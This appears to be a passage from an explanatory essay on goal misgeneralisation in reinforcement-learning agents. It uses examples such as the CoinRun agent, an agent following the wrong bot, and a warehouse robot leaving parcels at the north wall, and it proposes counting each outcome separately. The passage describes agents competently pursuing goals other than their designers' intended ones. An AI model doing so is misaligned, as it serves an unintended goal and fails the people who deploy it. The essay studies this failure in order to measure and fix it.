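Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that safe generalisation requires an agent to use its capabilities for the designer's intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes goal misgeneralisation as drawing "incorrect general lessons" from training data. Kirk and colleagues' score includes this requirement, because the test return counts only the rewards the designer specified. By that standard, the CoinRun agent generalises to new levels only when the coin is at the end.

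The agent that followed the wrong bot is the best argument for this requirement. If competence alone were enough, that agent would count as more generalisable than one that stood still, even though it earned less reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual ways of improving generalisation can do harm when an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, because a more accurate model of its environment helps it pursue the wrong goal.

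If generalisation requires pursuing the intended goal, whether an agent generalises also depends on what its designer wanted. The agent that chose the yellow star generalises if its designer wanted yellow objects, and fails if the designer wanted gems. Designers can't always say exactly what they want. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that intended solutions to complex problems are "mostly impossible to formalise", which is why developers teach them through examples.

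This dependence is less of a problem than it looks, because anyone who claims that the parcel robot generalises already has to specify which warehouses the claim covers, and can also specify what the robot is supposed to do there. A bigger problem is that a score based only on the intended goal groups the robot at the north wall with the robot circling the aisle.

Engineers can avoid this by counting each outcome separately. In 100 new warehouses with the dock in different places, the robot might deliver 10 parcels to the dock, leave 85 at the north wall and get stuck with 5. Someone measuring only competence would count 95 successes, while the robot's owner would count 10. From the separate counts, both would know that fixing the 85 misplaced parcels requires training with the dock in more varied places rather than more driving practice.
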